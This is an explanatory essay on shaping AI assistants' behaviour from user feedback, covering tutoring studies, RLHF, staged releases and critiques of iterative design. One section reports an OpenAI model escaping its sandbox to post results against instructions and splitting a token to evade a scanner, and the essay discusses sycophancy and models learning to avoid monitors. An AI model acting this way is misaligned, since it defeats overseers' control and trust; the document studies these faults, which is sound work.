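# Specifying AI behaviour from deployment feedback when users reward what is easy to measure

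## What does it mean to specify an AI's behaviour from deployment feedback?

Companies that build AI assistants usually begin with a rough account of how the assistant should behave, release a version, watch how people use it, and revise. After enough releases, users' reactions have settled many questions the designers had left open, such as how long a reply should be or how bluntly the assistant should correct a mistake. A company that works this way is specifying the assistant's behaviour from deployment feedback, which is the information that users' ratings, words and actions provide about a released system.

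Deployment feedback is attractive because users encounter situations no designer imagined. But they react to what they can see at the time, and much of what a developer wants from a system is not visible then.

### A tutor that students rate

Suppose a company builds a maths tutor on top of a chat model. It wants students to learn to solve on their own the kinds of problem they needed help with. Students can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A student with homework due in an hour asks about a quadratic equation, and the tutor can either give a hint or write out the solution. The student knows at once whether the reply helped with the homework, but finds out whether they learned anything only in an exam some weeks later, when nobody asks them to rate the reply.

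The *intended behaviour* is what the company would want the tutor to do on full reflection, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specification* is whatever determines the target behaviour in practice. It can be a written document, a set of tests, a reward signal for training, or a mixture of these. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended one. If the company counts thumbs-ups to find out whether students are learning, the number of thumbs-ups is its proxy for learning.

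Students' practice grades can rise while their learning suffers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of two AI maths tutors or none. GPT Base was an ordinary chat window. GPT Tutor, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, drew on teachers' input and steered students with hints. In practice sessions, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, the GPT Base students scored 17% below those who had never had a tutor, a loss that the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented. A company looking only at practice grades would rightly have preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but it would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base was better than no tutor. Asking the students would not have helped much, since PsyPost reports that GPT Base users thought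 they had learned as much as their classmates.

Ratings of single replies are closer to the imagined case. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied two AI tutors in an introductory programming course at Berkeley. Students could score a reply from 1 to 5 after each failed submission, and did so for about 38% of the sampled ones. They tended to call a reply helpful when they had used its suggestions in their next attempt. Other things equal, replies that correctly identified the mistake scored slightly worse, while those that gave guidance scored better. When a tutor gave the answer away, which was rare, students more often correctly applied the advice they took up (79% against 53% in the second of two semesters), which the researchers attributed to copying. But students showed no clear preference for revealed answers in their ratings, and all the measured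 features together predicted ratings poorly. Niousha and colleagues do not claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning.

Sometimes students like what teaches them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that the tools improved learning and that about 16 students thought they had made the course better for every one who thought they had made it worse. One student praised a tool for not giving homework answers right away. When students misjudge how much they have learned, the direction of the error also varies between groups. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* cites an earlier experiment in which undergraduates taught by active methods felt that they had learned less, but reports that medical students felt the opposite. The tutoring company therefore cannot tell from its thumbs-ups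 alone whether they are misleading.

A company could measure learning directly, but this takes time. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured it for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Students sat a 27-question test, spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and then sat a second test with new questions. Across 2,383 participants, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Each session on the mathematical half of the exam took a student more than two and a half hours. Companies use thumbs-up ratings because each takes a second to give and they receive thousands of them.

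### Why nobody can write the whole specification first

The company might drop the buttons and write down what good tutoring is. "Give hints before answers" is a sensible first rule, but it fails a student who has solved the problem and wants to check the result, a teacher preparing an answer key, and probably a student who has made four honest attempts and is about to give up. The company could write a reasonable exception for each case, but someone has to think of the case first.

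OpenAI has met the same difficulty on a much larger scale with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs something like case law to fill the gaps. It says that "be honest" is a good value but does not settle what to do when honesty and warmth conflict. It also says that no training process covers everything, because many rare situations appear only when models are used at scale.

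People are also better at recognising a fault than at describing behaviour without it, and early work on learning from human judgement started from this. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip although nobody had written a formula for a good one. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked whichever looked closer to a backflip. About 900 of these judgements were enough to teach the robot. The person had to keep watching, though, because when the feedback stopped early in training, some agents found odd ways to score well. One agent playing Pong batted the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

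Writing a rule down does not make a model follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, turned 225 clauses of the Model Spec into 596 short test conversations and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The figures are rough, because the cases were not weighted by importance or frequency and some of the rules are newer than the older models. They still show that a complaint about a released system can have two different causes. The tutor may have broken a good rule, in which case the training needs work, or it may have followed a bad rule, in which case more training on that rule makes things worse.

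### The deployment loop

Developers therefore work in a loop. They release a version, collect signals from users, interpret them, change something, check the new version and release it.

The signals come in two forms. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement the developer infers from what the user does. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of both to develop Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers recorded thumbs, "love" reactions, written comments and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, tracks whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code and whether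 the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. For the tutor, implicit signals might include rephrasing a question, moving on to the next problem or coming back the following day. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives one reason to rely on implicit signals, which is that requests for ratings get in the user's way.

Interpreting feedback is the step where most can go wrong. A thumbs-down on a hint may mean that the hint was false, that it was too vague, or that the student wanted the answer. Even a written comment can mix several things. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes splitting each message into its smallest self-contained parts, then deciding whether each part calls for a change to default behaviour, a refinement that holds only under some condition, or no update. Suppose a student writes that the tutor got a sign wrong, that she would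 like shorter replies the night before a test, and that she hates algebra. The sign error matters to everyone, the request for brevity applies only to her on such nights, and the remark about algebra should probably change nothing. Whether a model learns much from such material is less certain. When Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints as well as their positive or negative tone, the model improved on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

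Once the company has decided what a signal means, it can change the written rules, the tests or the training. It might add a rule that the tutor shows one worked step after three real attempts, and add twenty such conversations to the test set that every future version must pass. OpenAI does something similar with the Model Spec, adding cases found in real use to its test set and revising the rules based on deployment.

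Developers then check the new version on stored test cases, and often follow with an *A/B test*, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. At Meta, each group typically received 10% of traffic, and Nie and colleagues compared the groups over a week on how regularly people used the characters and how much the active users did. Engagement was the project's declared goal, so the test measured the goal directly. The tutoring company would find such a test harder to interpret, because heavier use over a week could mean that students are eager to learn or that they have become dependent on the tutor.

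Feedback loops run at very different speeds. Meta's produced 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025, while Cursor's can turn users' reactions into a new version about every five hours. That pace leaves little time for anyone to read the conversations, so developers have to do most of the interpreting in advance, when they write the code that converts a user's action into a number.

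### How companies train a chat model, and where users come in

Training begins with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches it to do so by training it to imitate example replies written by people or by other models. For the tutor, these might be transcripts of good teachers at work.

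Examples show the model what to copy, but they do not rank the many other replies it could produce. For that, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, and they train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The reward model gives each reply a score r. In the form that Nie and colleagues use, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

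σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scored reply's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the reward model learns to rank replies to the same prompt. A score has no meaning on its own, and comparing scores across prompts can mislead.

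In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Developers commonly add a penalty for differing too much from an earlier version of the model. The whole procedure, from collecting human choices to adjusting the policy, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The choices often come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines and may never have used the product.

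Developers can use data from users at each stage after pre-training. For fine-tuning, they can pick real conversations, generate several replies to each and keep the one that scores best. They can also train a reward model to predict thumbs-ups and add its score to the reward during reinforcement learning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that several signals with different weights together shape the final behaviour at this stage.

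Meta did not take that last step. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs-ups and continued conversations, but used them only to help choose among candidate replies for fine-tuning. One reason was that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. In a tutor, this bias would harm the teaching itself, because tutors often teach by asking the student questions.

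### One thumbs-up, three uses

A company can use the same rating to find faults (*diagnostic use*), to decide whether to release a version (a *launch test*), or to train the model to get higher ratings (a *training reward*). The risk depends on the use. Suppose that students give a thumbs-up to 60 of every 100 hints they rate and 80 of every 100 full solutions they rate, because they like finishing their homework.

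When feedback is used for diagnosis, a designer reads fifty conversations in which a student gave the tutor's hint a thumbs-down. She has the wrong hints fixed and leaves alone the good ones that impatient students disliked. The students' preference for solutions does little damage here because someone who knows what the tutor is for decides whether a rating should lead to a change. But she misses solutions that taught nothing and got a thumbs-up, because she reads only the conversations with a thumbs-down.

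The company might then run a launch test between two versions of the tutor. One gives hints 70% of the time and the other 40%, and both give full solutions otherwise. The first gets 66 thumbs-ups per hundred ratings and the second gets 72, so the company ships the second if it decides by ratings. The error from one launch is limited to the difference between two versions that people built and can inspect, but a dozen such launches could turn the tutor into a service that just gives answers, without anyone having chosen that.

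Designers can use thumbs-ups as a reward for training a model, as well as to choose between finished versions. Reinforcement learning tries out replies and reinforces those that score well, so hints become rarer even if no designer proposed giving fewer of them. If a solution with a compliment gets 85 thumbs-ups and the solution alone gets fewer, training will favour the compliment too. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

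At OpenAI, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had all three roles in the spring of 2025. The company treated a thumbs-down as a sign that something had usually gone wrong, compared thumbs ratings in A/B tests before launch, and used this data as an extra reward when training an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly more eager to please.

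## When does releasing early show developers what they intended?

Whether early release helps developers correct a fault depends on the fault. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update because people noticed the fault within days and the company still had the previous version. Advocates of early release think most faults can be noticed and reversed like this if developers release in small steps, while mistakes still do little harm. Critics think the most serious faults are the ones users never notice, or notice too late to do much about.

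### What OpenAI learned by releasing in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. The company feared malicious uses, so it first released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

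Outside researchers used that time to study the models. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, and OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Waiting longer would have had limited value, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

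Most of this evidence came from people looking for particular harms. OpenAI learned more from ordinary use of GPT-3. It kept the model on its own servers, and customers' software sent requests through an interface called an API, so the company could monitor them. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the results of two years of this. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malicious code, but it stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits made little difference to how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think short posts might be the greater risk.

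The standard tests of the time would not have shown this. OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write. Many also used prompts worded differently from those of real customers.

Release also exposed gaps in the rules. OpenAI admits it was slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had to see what people did with the model before it could decide what it wanted the model to refuse. This is the best evidence for advocates of early release, because the company was discovering part of what it intended as well as finding bugs.

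OpenAI turned this experience into a general policy in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It would release each system to a steadily widening group of people and improve it along the way, because a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory. It added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, which is a reason to release gradually even if the developer learns nothing from it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It depends on whether progress is sudden or gradual on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does cognitive work at least as well as people. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and they should treat those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says that it took this approach with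 GPT-2. If AI improves gradually, developers can best prepare for the next system by gaining experience with the current one, and releasing models makes later ones safer. OpenAI now believes that progress is gradual, but says that it may still restrict a risky model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

This argument holds only if the next system's faults resemble the current system's. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that, because a small gain in ability can produce a new kind of fault. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

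Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 post, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his view that the new statement favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 documents give his complaint about history some support. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and studied the effects between them, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it. The burden of proof also matters, because a company can only get evidence from real use by releasing the model.

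### Wentworth's account of how the loop breaks

The best-known criticism of this approach comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields, and that humanity will probably survive AI if developers can align it in the same way. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the danger should study the cases in which this process fails.

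Two such cases were already familiar. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that its developers get only one attempt, or a system might behave well during testing to deceive them. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are more robust, and he begins with problems that people hide.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time. He argues that RLHF works the same way. It removes faults that the human judges can see, but it also favours replies whose faults they tend to miss.

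This can happen without any deceit by the model. Suppose that a model's short answers contain an obvious slip 10% of the time, and judges catch every one. Its long, polished answers contain a subtle mistake 40% of the time, and judges catch one in ten of those mistakes. The judges will object to 10% of the short answers but only 4% of the long ones. Training on their objections therefore favours the style that is wrong four times as often, and the developer sees complaints fall.

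Sometimes people miss a problem because they don't know what to look for, even though nobody is hiding it. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks a future AI for a fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works and he publishes the plans. He never asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and running it as a generator gives him no reason to.

He might ask an AI which questions to ask, but he would then have to judge its answer. Wentworth compares him to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says that making it is a ceremony that lets people see distant places, the lord knows too little to choose between them. Hiring experts raises a similar problem, because people who know nothing about software engineering cannot easily tell a good engineer from a bad one.

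A fault can also take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have confirmed it. Its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

### Christiano's slow failure

For his last and most fundamental objection, Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In part one of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano compares persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A campaigner can learn to persuade by trying many messages and counting which ones work. There is no similar way to count good decisions, so someone helping Bob has to understand why a piece of advice should lead to one. Data can still improve the advice, but only if the helper knows how to interpret it.

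Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or making someone feel less uncertain and making them know more. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a response by a reader who doubts the scenario is likely enough to worry about, sums up why AI might widen these gaps. Easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue, but the advantage is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI takes over more work, society could therefore improve much more at what it can measure than at everything else.

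Christiano then describes how this could go wrong over many years. Companies pursue profit, at first by serving customers and later by manipulating them. Police forces try to reduce complaints and end up suppressing them. For a while people notice each problem and correct it with a better measure or a new restriction. Eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to correct by reasoning, so people make the corrections by trial and error too, and judge them by another measure. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

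Wentworth concludes from this that people cannot learn what they want by trial and error. Engineers in other fields usually know their goal, whereas in alignment finding the goal is a central part of the problem. If he is right, deployment feedback cannot specify an AI's behaviour on its own. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that feedback can play a more modest role. Customers' behaviour exposed the company to cases it had never considered, but did not determine its policy. People at OpenAI decided what they thought about those cases. Wentworth's objection is much stronger against a process that turns users' reactions directly into training rewards, because nobody makes that decision.

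### The replies

One reader of Wentworth's post objected that he treats the loop as something that either works or fails. The reader argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult, the fixes might decide whether it succeeds. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so extra research on RLHF matters only in a narrow range of cases. The reader thought the range was wider, and pointed out that Christiano is far less certain of disaster than Wentworth is. Much of this dispute is about what researchers should work on. A company improving a product can use the reader's point without settling the dispute, by asking whether training on feedback is likely to remove or conceal each fault.

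Another reader pointed out that societies already have ways of dealing with organisations that pursue bad measures. Companies that mistreat their customers lose them, governments lose elections, and courts step in when behaviour becomes bad enough. The organisation fails and its members move on to better ones. This fairly explains why Christiano's examples have not already ruined every institution. But these checks depend on people noticing that something is wrong and having somewhere else to go, and in Christiano's scenario people lose the ability to notice.

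A third reader thought irreversible catastrophe was a bigger obstacle than sudden progress. Iteration may eventually find a solution, but nobody can promise that it will within a given number of attempts. Suppose a fault takes n rounds to fix and each round takes time d, including the wait for the fault to appear. The developer succeeds only if n × d is less than the time left before the damage becomes permanent. Slow progress leaves more time, but not necessarily enough, particularly if the systems keep changing and each round partly addresses a new problem.

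The most detailed reply came three years later, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), from a researcher who has proposed training AI to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. The researcher asks whether an exceptionally careful team could start with a roughly corrigible AI and gradually make it fully corrigible. A comparison with algebra lessons explains the hope. A student who passes a test may have cheated, memorised a few tricks or read the answer from the examiner's face. The examiner can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Doing well under each of these conditions adds evidence that the student understands algebra, even if it doesn't prove it.

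The researcher still thinks the plan would probably fail. As a rough guess, the risk of disaster is 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The researcher and Wentworth disagree about whether failure is certain.

A commenter on this reply argued that people who measure one thing as evidence of another usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and may draw the opposite of the right conclusion. But the commenter accepted that some fields avoid this problem, and gave the example of market feedback, which can work when a reasonable share of customers can recognise a fault. This raises the question of exactly what must be true of a fault before feedback can correct it.

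### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and people's habits have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Developers use incremental deployment to try to avoid this dilemma. They release a system to a few people, learn what they can while change is still easy, and then widen access. This works for effects that a small group can reveal. If the tutoring company tries its maths tutor in one school for a month, it will probably find hints that are wrong or confusing, but it will not learn what happens when most students in a region have used the tutor for three years. By the time those students' exam results arrive, teachers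 may have redesigned their courses around the tutor, and students used to full solutions will object to getting hints again.

Collingridge recommended putting less effort into forecasting and more into keeping a technology easy to change. The tutoring company could keep its older versions running and leave some classes without the tutor for comparison. Both cost money, and the company will be most tempted to drop them when the product is doing well.

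### What has to be true of a fault

Releasing early is most likely to correct a fault when the people who can see the fault are also affected by it, because they then have a reason to respond. The fault has to appear soon enough for their response to come in time, and the developer has to be able to trace it to the model and put things right by changing the model. Real faults often meet only some of these conditions.

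OpenAI used feedback on ChatGPT answers flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for improving GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. This feedback covers only the mistakes someone recognised. A historian would spot a wrong date that a student might copy into an essay. Users also misjudge more generally what helps them.

How many users need to notice a fault depends on what the developer does with their feedback. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer with an invented reference and 20 realise it is invented. If those 20 report it and the developer reads the reports, it can find the fault. If the developer trains on average ratings, the 980 satisfied readers outweigh the 20, so feedback that is good enough for diagnosis can still be a bad reward.

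When a fault harms someone other than the user, even a fully informed user may have no complaint. A marketer who asks for persuasive advertisements for a worthless medicine will be pleased to get them, and the people who buy the medicine have no way to rate the output. OpenAI found promotions of this kind by monitoring how people used GPT-3. It also gives the less obvious example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit its users while worsening the information everyone else reads. To learn about such harms, a developer has to collect evidence from non-users or look for the harms on its own.

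Users who gradually lose a skill may not notice for a long time. Bastani and colleagues detected the harm that an ordinary chat tutor did to students only because they took the tutor away and set an exam. Companies do not normally test their customers this way. A programmer who is forgetting how to find bugs can still fix them with the tool, and may use it more as a result. The company then sees rising use, which looks like loyalty. If the loss took two years to become obvious, a team that released a new version every five hours would have shipped about 3,500 versions by then.

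The team would also struggle to work out which version was responsible. Tracing a harm to a model is difficult even when the harm happens quickly, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Once people could run the model on their own computers, OpenAI had to recognise its text wherever it appeared. The company built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to rely on alone. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the posts people wrote. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 495 of the others, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. With that accuracy on both kinds of post, the share would rise to about 91%.

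Broad social effects are even harder to trace. In 2022 OpenAI thought its models might already be having significant effects on jobs. It knew of cases where they had made copywriters more productive or contributed to job losses, but it did not know the net effect. Many other things influence employment, and user ratings cannot separate the model's contribution from the rest.

Even a fault that everyone recognises may be impossible to undo. Returning to an older model stops further harm, but it does not reverse the effects of advice that people have already followed. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot recall the copies. Christiano described a more extreme version of this problem on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that if AI systems became much more powerful than people, people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes, because almost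 everyone acting in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that tests these conditions when the developer has unusually good control. OpenAI had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company gave the model to a limited group of people inside OpenAI and monitored its use.

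In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's public instructions were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. This required getting out of its *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness that let it through. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions.

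In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when it needed the token. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company says limited, monitored use revealed it, so the discovery did not depend on bad user ratings. Users might well have given the model good ratings, since someone who wanted a faster training method got one and would have had to inspect the model's actions to learn how it had published the result.

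The two incidents also revealed different kinds of fault. OpenAI's instruction about Slack was clear and the model broke it, so the fault was in the training, not the specification. In the token case, OpenAI concluded that its checks on behaviour were incomplete. They approved or blocked individual actions, but a series of acceptable actions could still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

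OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout and can pause the work and alert the user. It also made the work easier for users to inspect. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

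Most of the conditions for a working loop held here. The faults appeared quickly, OpenAI could see them, and the model's own comments made one of them easy to trace. The effects were harder to undo. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The spread of a useful training method did little harm, but stolen data or a working cyberattack would have been just as hard to take back.

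Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but doubted that it had fixed the cause. He thinks iteration can work if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem, but becomes dangerous if they only patch symptoms. OpenAI did train the model as well as monitor it, and reports that improving results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But replaying old incidents cannot show how the model will behave in new situations. If OpenAI judged later versions by how rarely they set off the monitor, a model that had learned to avoid it would look the same as one that had stopped misbehaving.

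## What do users' ratings and actions measure?

OpenAI had to infer how its model was behaving from the alarms its monitor recorded, and developers who rely on users' reactions have a similar problem. A thumbs-up records that someone pressed a button after seeing a reply. Developers have to infer whether the reply was good, and that inference depends on who pressed the button and what they could tell about the reply at the time.

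### Thumbs and hearts

Users rate few replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google runs for its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 randomly chosen regular users sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. On Meta AI, users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies get one. Ratings were more common on Meta's 2022 research chatbot. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 4% of the largest version's replies and disliked about 3%.

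A figure of 1–3% also circulates for the share of users willing to provide explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure but did not measure it. The share of users who rate anything can be very different from the share of messages that get rated. In the data that Meta published in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users rated something, but fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages had a rating.

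A lack of feedback is weak evidence about the reply. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users. The most common reason people gave for not submitting feedback was that they had not known they could (35%), and another 27% lacked the time or interest.

Low response rates would matter less if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond. Suppose the maths tutor gives 10,000 replies and students are happy with 9,000 of them. Happy students rate one reply in 200 and unhappy students rate one in 20. The company receives 45 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, so its approval rate is 47% although students liked 90% of the replies. If a new version makes just as many mistakes but hides half of them from the students, approval rises to about 66%.

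Ratings also cluster in certain kinds of conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common when people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. People often used a heart to close a conversation warmly, so it may express thanks for the whole exchange or mean goodbye. They seldom reacted well to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

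Users' ratings do contain information. When Meta showed paid crowdworkers BlenderBot 3 replies that users had rated, the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Most dislikes were for nonsensical or off-topic replies, which anyone reading the conversation can spot. Because the crowdworkers read the same conversations as the users, their agreement is weak evidence about faults that the text doesn't reveal.

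Ratings have some connection with later behaviour too. Among new Meta AI users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the share with a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and with a thumbs-down, 7% lower odds. These differences are modest, since raising the odds by 8% would increase a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. The calculation allowed for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots may still be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

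Rare signals also take a lot of data to use. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an A/B test needs roughly 1.6 million replies in each group to detect a rise in hearts from 0.10% to 0.11% of replies. Meta has enough traffic for that, unlike a small tutoring company.

### Choosing between two answers

When a developer asks a user which of two answers is better, the user judges a reply they might not otherwise have rated. The judgement is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the user still picks one, and may not be able to tell that either is wrong.

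Why people use a model also affects what their ratings measure. Many public comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose between the answers. Liu and colleagues point out that these visitors come to evaluate models. The visitors' conversations are shorter than those in WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with ChatGPT models, and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

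Choices between two competent answers are hard to predict from the text. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to pick topics they wanted to know more about and question chatbots on them. Each worker spent at least 90 seconds on a topic and asked at least three questions. Some tasks showed one answer at a time and others showed two side by side. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The researchers removed workers who summarised their conversations poorly, which left 59 people and 1,336 questions.

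On the 695 side-by-side comparisons, models given only the question and the two answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, with accuracy falling to 61% without the mouse data and 63% without the gaze data. This is partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it. With short answers, the mouse was often far from what they were reading.

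The 64% figure is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 61%, which is still better than with the text alone. A company could also collect mouse movements from everyone without asking them anything, which worries the researchers on privacy grounds. But the model only predicts what people will say they prefer. A student may linger over a solution because it is absorbing or because it is confusing, and in either case the time doesn't show that the student learned from it.

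### What people write next

Users often judge a reply in their next message. Liu and colleagues sort these judgements into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the reply was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. A student who writes that the tutor dropped a minus sign in the second line gives the company much more information than one who clicks thumbs-down.

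How common such messages are depends heavily on what counts as one, and three studies of WildChat conversations reached very different figures. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a language model to look for feedback and found some in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one turn. In the labelled set that Wang and colleagues used, a GPT-4 classifier marked 12% of conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. Liu and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen conversations themselves and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked in these conversations and 74 others from Chatbot Arena.

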